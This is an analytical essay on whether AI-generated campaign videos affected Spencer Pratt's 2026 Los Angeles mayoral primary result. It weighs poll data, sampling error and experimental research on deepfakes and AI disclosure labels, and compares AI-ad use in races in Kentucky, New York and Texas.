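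Many of the independents were probably conservatives too, because only 14% of the Abundance Network sample called themselves Republicans, while 25% recalled voting for Trump.

The videos seem most likely to have helped Pratt with Republicans who paid little attention to city politics. The ballot did not show his party, so these voters had to find out about him some other way. A video of Pratt as Batman fighting Gavin Newsom's guards would make his politics clear very quickly, but his filmed ad, the television debate and coverage in the California Post could have done the same.

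### The finalists, distrust and fakery

The success of Bass and Raman, who avoided AI, is weak evidence against using it. Pratt was the only one of the three leading candidates with well-known AI videos, so we learn little more from the comparison than that he came third. He was still second when TIME (2026) published its article on the videos, and Scher opened his piece by quoting its view that they were "often effective". If about 14,900 of Raman's voters had chosen Pratt instead, he would have been in the runoff, even though the videos' effect on everyone else would have been the same.

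In Emerson's March poll, 57% of California voters said they were more concerned than excited about AI, while 20% said they were more excited. But someone can worry about AI and still enjoy the Batman video. The worry lost Pratt a vote only if someone who would otherwise have supported him objected to the videos strongly enough to choose another candidate or stay home. Many of the people most offended by the videos were Democrats who were never going to vote for him.

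Scher's last point is that if a candidate has to use fakery, "maybe the city isn't as bad as it looks." Voters do not seem to have drawn that conclusion. In Cygnal's *LA Mayor Poll* (2026), a mid-May survey by a Republican firm, 58% said Los Angeles was on the wrong track and 30% said it was headed in the right direction. In a poll from the same week, published by the conservative website Townhall (2026), 53% said "wrong direction" and more than 57% disapproved of how the city's leaders had handled the fire response and recovery.

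Most voters already thought the city was on the wrong track, but many of them did not want Pratt to fix it. Even if all his supporters held that view, more than half of the voters who held it chose someone else.

### What the polls measured

The polls are the best evidence about when Pratt gained support. The Los Angeles Times' *Poll shows Bass, Raman and Pratt in tight race for mayor* (2026) reports the March and late May polls by the University of California, Berkeley's Institute of Governmental Studies (IGS). Emerson College Polling also polled twice, and its *Bass leads primary for LA Mayor with 30% support* gives the May figures. UCLA Luskin's *Volatility Ahead in LA Mayor's Race* covers the public affairs school's own March poll. The table also includes one poll each from Tavern Research, Cygnal and Plymouth Union, which ran the Townhall poll.

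The first Pratt column shows his support among all likely voters. The last three columns show decided shares, meaning each candidate's share of the voters who named a choice.

| Poll | Likely voters | Undecided | Pratt, all | Pratt, decided | Raman, decided | Bass, decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson, March 7–9 | 350 | 51% | 10% | 20% | 18% | 41% |
| Berkeley IGS, March 9–15 | 840 | 26% | 14% | 19% | 23% | 34% |
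| UCLA, March 15–29 | 813 | 40% | 11% | 18% | 15% | 42% |
| Tavern Research, May 1–4 | 531 | 29% | 18% | 25% | 23% | 31% |
| Emerson, May 9–10 | 350 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 23% | 36% |
| Plymouth Union, May 14–18 | 600 | 31% | 21% | 31% | 18% | 34% |
| Cygnal, May 15–18 | 500 | 25% | 22% | 29% | 24% | 33% |
| Berkeley IGS, May 19–24 | 1,351 | 10% | 22% | 24% | 28% | 29% |
| Primary result, June 2 | – | – | – | 25.5% | 29.0% | 34.3% |

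Pratt's support rose from 10% to 22% between Emerson's March and May polls, while Raman's doubled and Bass's rose from 20% to 30%. All three could gain because the undecided share fell from 51% to 16%. Among voters who named a candidate, Pratt's share rose from about 20% (10/49) to about 26% (22/84). That gain of about six points is half his gain among all voters polled. The same adjustment reduces his eight-point gain in the IGS polls to about five and a half points.

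(The method assumes that undecided voters will eventually split the same way as everyone else. That is often wrong, but it is better than ignoring them.)

Sampling error makes the Emerson increase even less certain. If a pollster interviews n people at random and a candidate's true support is p, about 19 polls in 20 will come within 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n) of p. For a candidate at 20% in a sample of 350, that is about four points either way. The margin is wider for decided voters, because only about 170 people in Emerson's March sample had named a candidate, and wider again for a change between two polls, because both have sampling error. By this formula, Pratt's six-point gain in Emerson has a margin of about eight points, so chance alone could explain it. His gain in the IGS polls was probably real, because their samples were larger and its margin is about four points. Pollsters also weight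 their samples to match the electorate, which makes the true margins somewhat wider.

Raman had no AI videos, yet her share of decided voters rose from about 23% to 28% in the IGS polls and from 18% to 23% in Emerson's. Pratt's gains were only a point or so larger, a difference much too small for these polls to detect. If the videos had been winning him many votes, he would probably have pulled away from her.

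But Raman is an imperfect comparison because she had more room to grow as people learned about the candidates. She had entered the race only in February, and Abundance Network found that 44% of likely voters were still unfamiliar with her name in early May, compared with 32% for Pratt. The videos could therefore have helped Pratt somewhat even if both candidates made similar gains.

### Before and after the Batman video

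Pratt already had about 25% of decided voters in a Tavern Research poll that finished interviewing on May 4, the day before Curran posted the Batman video and two days before the televised debate. He had about 28% of decided voters on another question in the same poll, which listed every candidate on the ballot. He had been at 18% to 20% in the March polls, so most of his rise probably came before the best-known AI videos existed.

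The filmed Airstream ad is a more plausible cause of the early rise, because it came out two days before Tavern's interviews began. But the poll cannot show that the ad persuaded anyone, and some of the rise may have come earlier in the spring.

Tavern's 25% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so Pratt's support could have risen or fallen by several points between early May and the primary. Any change would also reflect the debate, Trump's praise, the unions' ads and everything else that happened in those four weeks. Pratt missed the runoff by 3.5 points. Given these polls, the AI videos could have lost him enough votes to miss second place or won him enough to prevent a much larger defeat.

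The next poll, by Emerson, cannot separate the effect of the Batman video from that of the debate, because it interviewed voters on the weekend after both. A pollster would have needed to interview people in the day between the two, or at least ask which they had seen. Even then, the effects would have been hard to separate, since some people may have watched the debate because they had just seen the video.

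There is some evidence that the debate mattered. It was the only one with all three leading candidates, and the Los Angeles Times noted that a huge influx of donations to Pratt followed it. But donations may come from people who already support a candidate, and shares in the polls barely moved. Pratt had 25% of decided voters in Tavern's poll before the debate and 26% in Emerson's afterwards. Raman's rivals said she had done badly in the debate, but her share of decided voters did not fall.

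Emerson's May poll is a weak basis for precise claims. Only 350 of the 1,000 people it surveyed statewide were likely voters in Los Angeles, though news reports and lists of polls sometimes give the sample as 1,000. Paul Mitchell, vice president of the voter data firm Political Data Inc., said the poll was "too young, too Latino and too few people", according to the Miami Herald. When Emerson asked undecided voters which way they were leaning, Raman moved ahead of Pratt by less than half a point.

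The mid-May polls from Plymouth Union and Cygnal put Pratt at 29% to 31% of decided voters, so the videos and the debate may have given him a temporary lift. The title of Antonicello (2026), in *Spencer Pratt*, calls him "A Political Novelty That Wore Off", which would fit a rise followed by a decline. But Berkeley IGS began its interviews a day after both polls ended and put Pratt at 24%, and the gap is more likely to reflect a difference between pollsters than a sudden collapse. Pollsters differ in how they find respondents and decide who is likely to vote, and some consistently get better results for one party. Cygnal works for Republican candidates.

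Polls from the last weeks also disagreed about who was ahead. One in May by David Binder Research, a Democratic firm, had Raman two points ahead of Pratt. *Democrats Are Ditching Karen Bass* (Delfin, 2026) reports that a McLaughlin & Associates poll for the California Post had Pratt in first place at 30.1%. That poll also had him leading among Hispanic voters with 33%, but he went on to do badly in Latino neighborhoods.

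The late-May IGS poll, the largest public poll of the race, was much closer. It had the three candidates in the order they finished, and Pratt's share among decided voters was about a point below his result. The poll had already put him third, but his fall to third during the count surprised many people who had followed him online.

### What voters thought of him

No public poll seems to have asked Los Angeles voters about the AI videos. The closest is a Plymouth Union poll question about recent information on Pratt, which made 28% much more likely to support him and 40% much less likely. Townhall presents this as a measure of how media coverage had affected voters.

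That result looks bad for Pratt, but the question covers far more than the videos. People are also poor judges of what has changed their minds. A committed Democrat who never considered Pratt may say that the latest news made her "much less likely" to vote for him when she means that she dislikes him.

The IGS polls are better evidence of a backlash. In March, 28% of likely voters had an unfavorable view of Pratt, about 17% had a favorable one, and 55% had no opinion. By late May, 57% had an unfavorable view and 25% a favorable one. His unfavorable rating rose 29 points and his favorable rating about eight, so as people learned about Pratt, most of them came to dislike him.

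Scher could reasonably have cited those numbers, since videos that show the mayor as the Joker and other Democrats as murderous aristocrats may well annoy people who voted for them. But in the same period voters also learned that Pratt was a Republican, saw union ads against him, and heard Trump praise him while IGS was conducting its May interviews. A Republican with no AI videos would probably have become unpopular in Los Angeles too, though perhaps more slowly.

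Pratt could do well in a crowded primary even if he was unpopular with most people, as long as a large minority was enthusiastic. His eight-point gain in favorable views matched his eight-point gain in raw support. If the videos made a few conservatives more likely to vote and many Democrats angrier, they could have helped him in June and hurt him badly in November.

The videos also reached fewer local voters than their view counts suggest. More than a week after the Batman video came out, about 30% of likely voters in the Plymouth Union poll had never heard of Pratt. Tavern had found 32% just before the video's release. The two firms may have worded the question differently, but Pratt's sudden national fame had not made him much better known among Los Angeles voters by mid-May.

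Emerson's May poll also casts some doubt on the idea that the videos won over young people. Pratt had the support of 13% of voters under 40 and 25% of those over 60. He had 30% of men and 16% of women, so he may still have appealed to young men. Emerson's release does not break down the results by age and sex together, and its sample of young men would have been tiny.

### The fire, fame and party

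Karen North, the digital media professor, told TIME that the AI videos did not cause Pratt's rise. She credited his effective criticism of the city's handling of the fire, which drew on his own loss and on widespread anger. The timing supports her, since he was already second in the UCLA poll in March. Cygnal's survey also supports her, because it found that the strongest arguments for him were his story as a Palisades survivor and his position on public safety. In the Plymouth Union poll, nearly half of Harris voters disapproved of the city's response to the fires.

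Anger about the fire was not enough for a citywide majority. When Tavern asked for the most pressing issue facing the city, 47% chose the cost of living, 20% homelessness and 10% public safety. Pratt talked mostly about homelessness and public safety. His claim that City Hall had let his house burn down was memorable but offered little to renters worried mainly about housing costs.

*The Hills* gave Pratt an audience and press interest that few first-time candidates can expect. But 59% of Democrats in Cygnal's poll said his reality television career made them less likely to vote for him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump likes Pratt. Will that help, or hurt?* (2026).

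A connection with Trump was worse, putting off 65% of Democrats in the same poll. Among all voters, 50% said it made them less likely to support Pratt and 24% said more likely. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at several California universities, imagined Bass doing "a happy dance" backstage after Trump praised Pratt. These answers have the same weakness as the Plymouth Union question, because many of the people who said "less likely" never intended to vote for Pratt. Still, a Republican in Los Angeles needs many Democratic votes, and Pratt's party could easily explain a loss of this size even if the AI videos lost him no votes.

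Cygnal also asked people to choose again after hearing messages about the candidates, including Pratt's best arguments. His support rose from 22% to 25%, but the undecided share fell from 25% to 16%, so his share of decided voters barely changed, from 29% to 30%. Cygnal, a firm friendly to Pratt, still presented the result as a sign that he could win.

The remaining explanation is that Pratt's field organization was weak, as some critics said after the count. Emerson's age figures make this plausible. Raman had 31% of voters under 40, who tend to return their ballots late, and she needed to get them to vote at all. Mark DiCamillo, who directs the IGS polls, told the Los Angeles Times before the primary that the race would "boil down to turnout." Weak organization could account for some of the 3.5-point gap, but it is unlikely to explain the whole ten-point difference from Caruso.

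### The runoff he would have faced

The IGS poll in late May also asked registered voters about possible runoffs:

| Matchup | First candidate | Second candidate | Neither or would not vote | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bass against Pratt | 47% | 29% | 12% | 12% |
| Raman against Pratt | 45% | 28% | 11% | 16% |
| Raman against Bass | 32% | 28% | 25% | 15% |

(Some lists of polls give Pratt 22% against Bass, but that appears to be an error. The Blaze also reported her lead as 18 points.)

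Most voters who preferred another candidate in the primary did not move to Pratt. His support rose seven points, from 22% in the primary question to 29% against Bass, while hers rose 21 points, from 26% to 47%. Raman gained about as much as Bass when matched against him. The gains are approximate because the primary figures cover likely voters and the runoff figures cover all registered voters, but Pratt's gain was only about a third as large as Bass's or Raman's.

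Tavern had found something similar before the AI videos spread. Bass led Pratt 66% to 34% after Tavern used a statistical model to divide undecided voters between the two. In its memo, Tavern said she led mostly because more people knew she was a Democrat than knew Pratt's party. Raman led him by only 53% to 47%, but just 107 people answered that question, so the result is weak evidence.

Caruso had been in a far better position at this stage. The Los Angeles Times (2022) reported that a poll just before the 2022 primary had Bass ahead of him by only 37% to 33%, with 30% undecided. That gave him 47% of decided voters, and he finished the runoff with 45%. By the same calculation, Pratt had 38% of decided voters against either Bass or Raman. A few more points in June would have given Pratt five more months to campaign, but he would have needed to win over many people who already disliked him.

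## What do experiments show about AI-made political advertising?

Experiments suggest that a realistic AI-made political video can persuade people about as well as a filmed one, and that most viewers don't realize AI made it. A disclosure label sometimes makes viewers trust the ad or its sponsor less, though the label's effect on votes is probably small. A single political ad of any kind usually changes few votes. No published experiment appears to have tested open satire like the Batman video, so these findings are only indirect evidence about Pratt's videos.

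### How an ad experiment works

A researcher recruits a sample of voters and randomly assigns each to watch either a political ad or a placebo, such as a car insurance commercial. Both groups then say how they would vote. Because the assignment is random, each group should have about the same share of Republicans, young people and people angry about the fire. Any difference between the groups' answers, called the persuasion effect, is therefore due to the ad or to luck.

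No such comparison exists for Pratt's primary. Los Angeles voters who watched the Batman video on X were probably more conservative and more interested in Pratt than those who didn't, so they would have voted for him at a higher rate even if the video had no effect.

Luck is a serious problem in small experiments. With n people in each group and a candidate whose support is p, the margin of error for the difference in support between two groups is about 1.96 × √(2p(1−p)/n). For a candidate at 25%, two groups of 500 give a margin of more than five percentage points either way. Reducing it to one point takes about 14,400 people per group. Researchers can use fewer people if they adjust for party, age and similar traits, but one small experiment still cannot measure the effect of a typical ad on votes.

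### How much ordinary ads change votes

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) combined 59 experiments that tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 Americans during the campaign. The average ad moved vote choice 0.7 percentage points in its sponsor's favor, with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the true average could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about two points. Ads had a clearer effect on how much people liked a candidate, but only by 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

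*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) found somewhat bigger effects in a larger set of tests. It covered 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had run on 617 of their own ads, with more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had access to every experiment on the testing company's platform, so campaigns could not keep failed ads out of the data. The table applies the average effects from both studies to the 853,892 people who voted for mayor of Los Angeles in June. "Down-ballot" means races below the presidency.

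| Ads | Average effect on vote choice | Votes gained if every Los Angeles voter had seen one |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 presidential | 0.7 points | about 6,000 |
| 2018 down-ballot | 2.3 points | about 19,600 |
| 2020 down-ballot | 1.2 points | about 10,200 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 points | about 6,800 |

Pratt finished 29,804 votes behind Raman. An ad as effective as the 2018 average would have needed to reach about 930,000 voters to close that gap, more people than voted in the election, if it took votes from all his rivals in proportion to their support. If it took votes only from Raman, it would have needed to reach about 650,000. The Batman video probably reached far fewer voters than that.

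The effects varied from ad to ad. Hewitt and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 1.5 points for the 2018 ads, so an unusually persuasive one might have had an effect of nearly four points. The Batman video could have been well above or below average. But these estimates come from people who answered immediately after watching, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in a real campaign. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital ads in a randomized field experiment. The ads appeared more than 1.1 million times and had only a small effect on precinct-level Democratic vote share.

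It is also hard to guess which ads will work. Hewitt and colleagues tested many popular theories and found limited evidence at best for any of them. Features that seemed to help in 2018 often failed to help in 2020. One plausible theory, that ordinary people make good messengers, would favor Sonoiki's Pilates class over Curran's superheroes. Another, that cheap-looking ads do worse, would count against AI slop.

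### Do AI-made videos persuade as well as filmed ones?

The most direct recent comparison is *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, a Utah Valley University study by Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026). The researchers asked 632 Americans how they would vote on an invented ballot measure about federal housing assistance. Each person then watched one of four videos, either real or AI-generated and either for or against the measure, and answered again. According to TechBuzz News (2026), the researchers had filmed two colleagues reading the same script, then used AI to replace one person's face and voice with the other's. This is a good design because it keeps the words the same and changes only how the video was made.

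Amacher and colleagues found that the real and AI videos changed people's opinions by similar amounts, with no statistically significant difference. They conclude that deepfakes influence voters "just as effectively as real media", which goes further than their data allow because the sample was small and they give no confidence interval. If they had measured a yes-or-no vote, the difference between groups of about 316 would have had a margin of error of roughly eight points, more than ten times the average effect of a 2016 presidential ad. The study also had no group that watched an unrelated video, so some of the change may have come from answering the same question twice.

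Higher Ground Labs' *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024) reports on a much larger test of actual campaign material, run in August 2024. Professional agencies used varying amounts of AI to make 15 short videos and images about abortion, intended to influence the presidential vote. The test included 37,867 adults in 11 battleground states, some of whom saw a placebo. Ads made with AI sometimes did as well as human-made ones, though not consistently, and there was no sign of a backlash. The summary gives no effect sizes. Higher Ground Labs funds political technology for Democrats and had an interest in finding that AI was safe to use, but the report is more believable because it acknowledges mixed results.

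Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people false material linking a politician to a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. Fake videos lowered people's opinion of the politician and their intention to vote for him or her, while fake text did not. Videos made with ordinary editing did as much damage as those made with AI, though AI may make such videos quicker to produce.

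An older experiment on the 2020 Democratic primary supports the same conclusion. Christopher Lucas and his colleagues presented Americans with a made-up scandal about Elizabeth Warren as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a skit by an impersonator. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the deepfake deceived about 42% of viewers and was no more deceptive than the other formats. The video tools of 2020 were much worse than Seedance, so a modern deepfake might deceive more people.

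AI video may not be more moving than text. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preregistered experiment on international relations, compared an AI-generated video with written versions of the same material. The researchers expected the video to produce the strongest emotional response, but it did not. The experiment did not test campaign ads, and a foreign-policy scenario is unlikely to be as entertaining as Curran's work.

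### Can a video hurt someone if nobody believes it?

A question closer to the Batman video, which was obvious fantasy, is whether deepfakes hurt politicians even when viewers doubt they are real. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some watched a genuine speech, and others watched a deepfake of either Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the Capitol rioters or a moderate Dutch politician attacking immigrants. Viewers found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches but still thought less of the politicians afterwards.

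The philosopher Cailin O'Connor said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings even when they know it is synthetic. So the Batman video might have made some people dislike Bass slightly more without deceiving them.

The comparison is imperfect because Pelosi's supporters reacted worst, probably because she seemed to be expressing views they hated, while viewers who get the Joker joke learn nothing new about what Bass believes. The damage in the Hameleers experiment had also mostly faded within a week. The Batman video got most of its views on X four weeks before the June 2 primary, so any similar effect would have worn off by election day unless people kept seeing the videos, though it could have lasted long enough to influence people who mailed their ballots early.

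Many of the Pratt videos attack the condition of the city as well as its mayor. *False failures, real distrust* tested something loosely similar, a deepfake of an infrastructure failure. Among about 300 Americans, those who saw the deepfake scored 3.48 on a measure of distrust in government, against 3.19 in the control group. The difference may be very small, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.57. Among about 310 people in Singapore, the deepfake had no detectable effect. Los Angeles voters might have reacted even less than the Americans in this study, because most already thought their city was on the wrong track.

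### Do viewers recognize AI video?

Only 16.4% of people who watched an AI video in the Utah experiment recognized it as AI-made, even after the researchers told them it might be fake. 58.7% thought it was real, and the rest were unsure. Democrats, Republicans and independents did about equally badly. People who said they were extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than those unfamiliar with them.

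Participants seem to have had almost no ability to tell real videos from deepfakes. Across both kinds, they guessed "deepfake" 19.3% of the time. If about half the participants saw each kind, roughly 22% of those who watched a real video must have called it a deepfake, a higher rate than among those who watched a deepfake.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether people or AI had made a picture, video or text, but only 12% felt confident that they could, according to Search Engine Journal's *Pew*. The Utah results suggest that this low confidence is justified. Among people who watched an AI video and were very or extremely confident in their guess, 58% were wrong and 16% were right.

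The Utah videos showed an unknown person talking to a camera, which is easy to fake and gives viewers few clues that it is fake. They are a better guide to Sonoiki's Pilates video, which shows ordinary strangers in a believable room, than to Curran's superheroes.

### Whom does a label hurt?

The best-known early study of AI labels on political ads came from New York University in 2024. About 1,000 people watched ads for fictional county commission candidates, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. The ads carried a label required by Michigan, one required by Florida, or no label.

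Scott Brennen, who led the study, explained the results in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Labels made people think less of the candidate who had used AI, though the effects were small and many viewers never noticed the label. On attack ads, the label hurt the attacker and didn't change how people saw the target. Labels lowered people's opinions of candidates from their own party and those with no party, but hardly affected their opinions of the other party's candidates because those were already so low.

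Later studies agree that labels can reduce trust but are less clear about whether they change minds. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people. An AI label made a news article about a proposed policy seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) measured persuasion directly, with 1,601 participants who read messages about public policies with a label crediting AI, a label crediting a human, or no label. Messages with the AI label were about as persuasive as those with no label, with a difference of 0.11 points on the study's scale (95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96). Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that AI was the author, so the similar results were not simply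 due to people overlooking the label.

Text about policy is very different from a video about a candidate, and the one recent study of AI labels on a mayoral ad was less reassuring for campaigns. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants made two versions of a mock ad from the same script, one ordinary and one in which AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Respondents recorded their reactions moment by moment. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval of the message "declined sharply" when a label appeared. The label reduced trust even in the version made without AI, so viewers were reacting to the label itself.

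That result calls for caution because the article gives neither a sample size nor an effect on vote choice, and political consultants have an interest in showing that labeling rules do harm. The label also described the ad as "manipulated or generated" by AI. California's required wording does not include "manipulated", and Brennen's team found that wording matters. Large labels also reduced trust more than small labels, which many viewers did not notice.

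Labels do not reliably protect the target either. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* found that both political and non-political deepfakes still influenced people who had read a warning. The evidence on corrections is mixed. In the Hameleers experiment, a fact-check made viewers more certain that the video was fake but did not repair the politician's reputation, while Dan found that journalists' fact-checks did reduce the damage.

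The NYU result suggests that a label on a video attacking Bass would have hurt Pratt more than it helped her. But his supporters made most of the videos, and none of these experiments tested labels on videos made by a candidate's supporters.

Voters rarely see labels on AI-made campaign images. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) flagged 6.1% of the campaign images it sampled as AI-made and found almost no disclosure of AI use. The 6.1% is approximate because detection software makes mistakes.

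### Why distrust of AI need not cost votes

In the Pew Research Center's latest survey, of 5,119 American adults, 40% expected AI to make society worse, nearly two-thirds thought it was advancing too quickly, and 49% said they used chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). The last two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a tenth of Americans use chatbots despite thinking AI is advancing too quickly. Voters can similarly disapprove of AI ads and still vote for the candidate in one.

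In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 44.7% of 1,000 people said that a campaign's use of AI would make them less likely to support a candidate. They were judging an imaginary candidate about whom they knew only the use of AI, so the result is only limited evidence for Scher's argument that public distrust of AI lost Pratt votes. Real voters also know the candidate's party and have opinions about the incumbent, and a Republican who is furious with Bass is unlikely to switch to her because of a Batman video.

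People also have to notice the AI before they can object to it, and the Utah experiment suggests that they often won't. Even when they do, the message may work about as well, since the AI label had no detectable effect on average persuasion in the study of policy messages.

Distrust might still have mattered in Los Angeles because Pratt needed to win over Democrats, who were less tolerant of AI than his Republican base. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a May poll by Siena University and the New York Times in which 42% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans called AI "mostly bad". Even so, 58% of Democrats did not call it mostly bad.

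### What the experiments leave out

In almost all these studies, participants watched a video once and answered questions within minutes. A Los Angeles voter on X could have seen Pratt as Batman, then as Luke Skywalker, then in clips on the evening news. Coppock and colleagues point out that they measured the effect of one additional ad, not of a whole campaign. If each viewing adds a little, the total could be large. In the Hameleers experiment, a second viewing deepened the damage to Pelosi's reputation but did not have the same effect on the Dutch politician's. Repetition can also make people tire of a joke, as Steve Bannon feared.

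Researchers also choose who sees the ads in an experiment, including people who would never have clicked on them. Most people who saw Curran's videos had them recommended by a feed or shared by a friend. A video from a friend may be more persuasive than the same video in a survey, because it shows that someone the viewer likes supports Pratt. But that friend probably has similar politics, so the video may reach few people whose minds it could change.

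The experiments also do not measure what happens when a video becomes news, as the Pratt videos did, and opponents respond to it. Surveys that show a clip to people in isolation cannot capture that exchange.

Political ads may affect donations and turnout more than they persuade voters, though experts disagree. Brennen told Marketplace that ads do little to change which candidate people choose but can affect mobilization, fundraising and turnout. Hewitt and colleagues cite research suggesting that television ads work mainly through persuasion. FiftyPlusOne speculates that the Pratt videos helped him spread among influencers who already liked him, and so brought in followers and money but few votes. That fits the share of his donors who lived outside the city, but nobody has run an experiment that shows some people an AI video and then tracks who donates. Turnout is easier to study because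 voter files record who voted. About 39% of registered voters took part in June, so campaigns had many more people they could mobilize.

The biggest gap in this research is satire. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) classifies political AI by whether its use is obvious or hidden and whether it promotes or attacks someone. Most deepfake experiments test hidden attacks, but the people who make political content usually prefer obvious or promotional uses, partly because these carry less legal and reputational risk. The Batman video is obvious, and it attacks Bass while promoting Pratt. Axios wrote that the Pratt ads worked "more like memes than deepfakes". Studies of fake scandals and talking heads offer little evidence on whether a good joke wins votes or only amuses people who have already decided.

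A useful test would show some voters an AI video, some a filmed version with the same script, and some a placebo. The Batman video would be a poor choice because filming the ballroom scene would cost more than most researchers could afford. Sonoiki's Pilates video would be much easier to film, since it needs only four actors and a studio, and it might also persuade a Democrat.

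## How have other candidates fared when AI ads were used?

Most candidates who used AI ads in well-known recent races lost. Andrew Cuomo lost the 2025 election for mayor of New York, and Ken Paxton lost the 2026 Senate race in Texas. Republicans, who ran most of the AI ads in the 2026 midterms, did badly across the country. The best-known counterexample is the primary that Kentucky congressman Thomas Massie lost after AI ads attacked him. But these candidates differed in party, money and popularity, so their results are poor evidence of whether the ads worked.

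### Kentucky

Massie, a Republican and prominent Trump critic, lost the May 19 primary in Kentucky's fourth district to Ed Gallrein, whom Trump had endorsed. One AI ad accused Massie of cheating on the "America First" movement and of being in a "throuple" with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, two left-wing House Democrats. It included an AI-made shot of him escorting the two women into a room. The AI ads in this race came from super PACs, a type of independent committee, and Schneid reported that both sides complained about them. It is unclear whether the "throuple" ad carried an AI label.

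Massie blamed the result partly on misinformed voters and told NBC that the AI material was "actually very effective on the Boomers." He could be right, since hardly anyone would have taken the romance literally, but viewers could still have absorbed the message that he was too friendly with Democrats. But a losing candidate has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, and nobody seems to have polled older voters in the district about the ads.

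Gallrein won even though AI ads targeted him too. *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) cites an early May Louisville Public Media report on deepfake ads against both him and Massie. If AI ads decided the race, those attacking Massie must have been much more effective than those attacking Gallrein. Trump's endorsement is a simpler explanation in a Republican primary.

The race also had a great deal of ordinary advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political ads, put total spending in this single House district at $33 million in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). That is almost nine times what Pratt's campaign spent in Los Angeles. Nearly a third of the spending came in the last week, and outside groups paid for 77% of the advertising in the final stretch. With so many ads running at once, the result cannot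 show what the AI ads added.

### New York

Cuomo, a former governor, ran for mayor against Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist. One of his campaign's AI ads showed him working jobs from subway conductor to stockbroker, according to The Donut (2026), a news digest. It is unclear whether that ad carried a label. His campaign also made AI ads about Mamdani, which drew widespread criticism, as FiftyPlusOne noted.

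Mamdani won with just over half the vote, after a campaign known for short videos filmed around the city. The Bulwark's *The Slop Doctrine* describes the videos as full of bodega workers, students and city employees, with gray hair, hijabs, yarmulkes and imperfect features. The contrast with Cuomo seems to support Bill Scher's argument that voters prefer candidates who avoid AI.

Cuomo had bigger problems than his AI videos. He had resigned as governor in 2021 over sexual harassment allegations, which he denied. After losing the June 2025 Democratic primary to Mamdani, he ran against him in November as an independent in a heavily Democratic city. A Republican candidate also took some of the votes Cuomo needed. His best-known AI ads may have hurt him, but he was already behind when they appeared in October.

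The jobs ad also had little in common with the Pratt videos, apart from the software. Cuomo's campaign made the ad, a fairly mild promotion of his experience, while Pratt's fans made videos mocking the mayor.

### Texas

The Texas Senate race had more AI advertising than either of these, and nearly all of the prominent examples attacked James Talarico, a 37-year-old Democratic state representative and seminary student. He faced Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general. Three sponsors made deepfakes of Talarico.

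The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, released the first in March. In a video of nearly a minute and a half, an AI-made Talarico reads aloud posts the real Talarico wrote. The Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) reported that the committee wanted to highlight what it called his "extreme statements" on transgender people, Christianity and the border. The words "AI GENERATED" appeared in small text in a corner for about three seconds near the start, and again as the fake Talarico spoke, according to the television station KEYT.

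In June a conservative group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI ads over several days. In one, Talarico wears a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about giving children hormones. In another, he is a disheveled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary." The group spent six figures on the ad campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026), and the ads had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook.

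Tuquero checked these ads against Talarico's record and found that several began with something he had really said. He had told an interviewer that he loved the transgender children who came to lobby at the state capitol. But he said in June that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors, so the song badly misrepresented his position. Another ad shows him rolling out a welcome mat at the border for cheering men with guns and tattoos. He had actually said that the border should have a welcome mat and "a lock on the door."

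Paxton's own campaign went further than the NRSC, which had used Talarico's real words. In its September ad, Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue about God and gender. Talarico replied that his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race" and that he had tried to ban such deepfakes (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Texas already bans political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, but Paxton posted this one before that period began.

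James Talarico beat Ken Paxton in the 2026 Texas Senate election. CBS News projected his victory on election night (*James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats*, 2026). He was the first Democrat Texas had elected to the Senate since 1988 (Cobler, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*, 2026). He had 60% of the vote, with officials still counting, when Radcliffe wrote *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* (2026).

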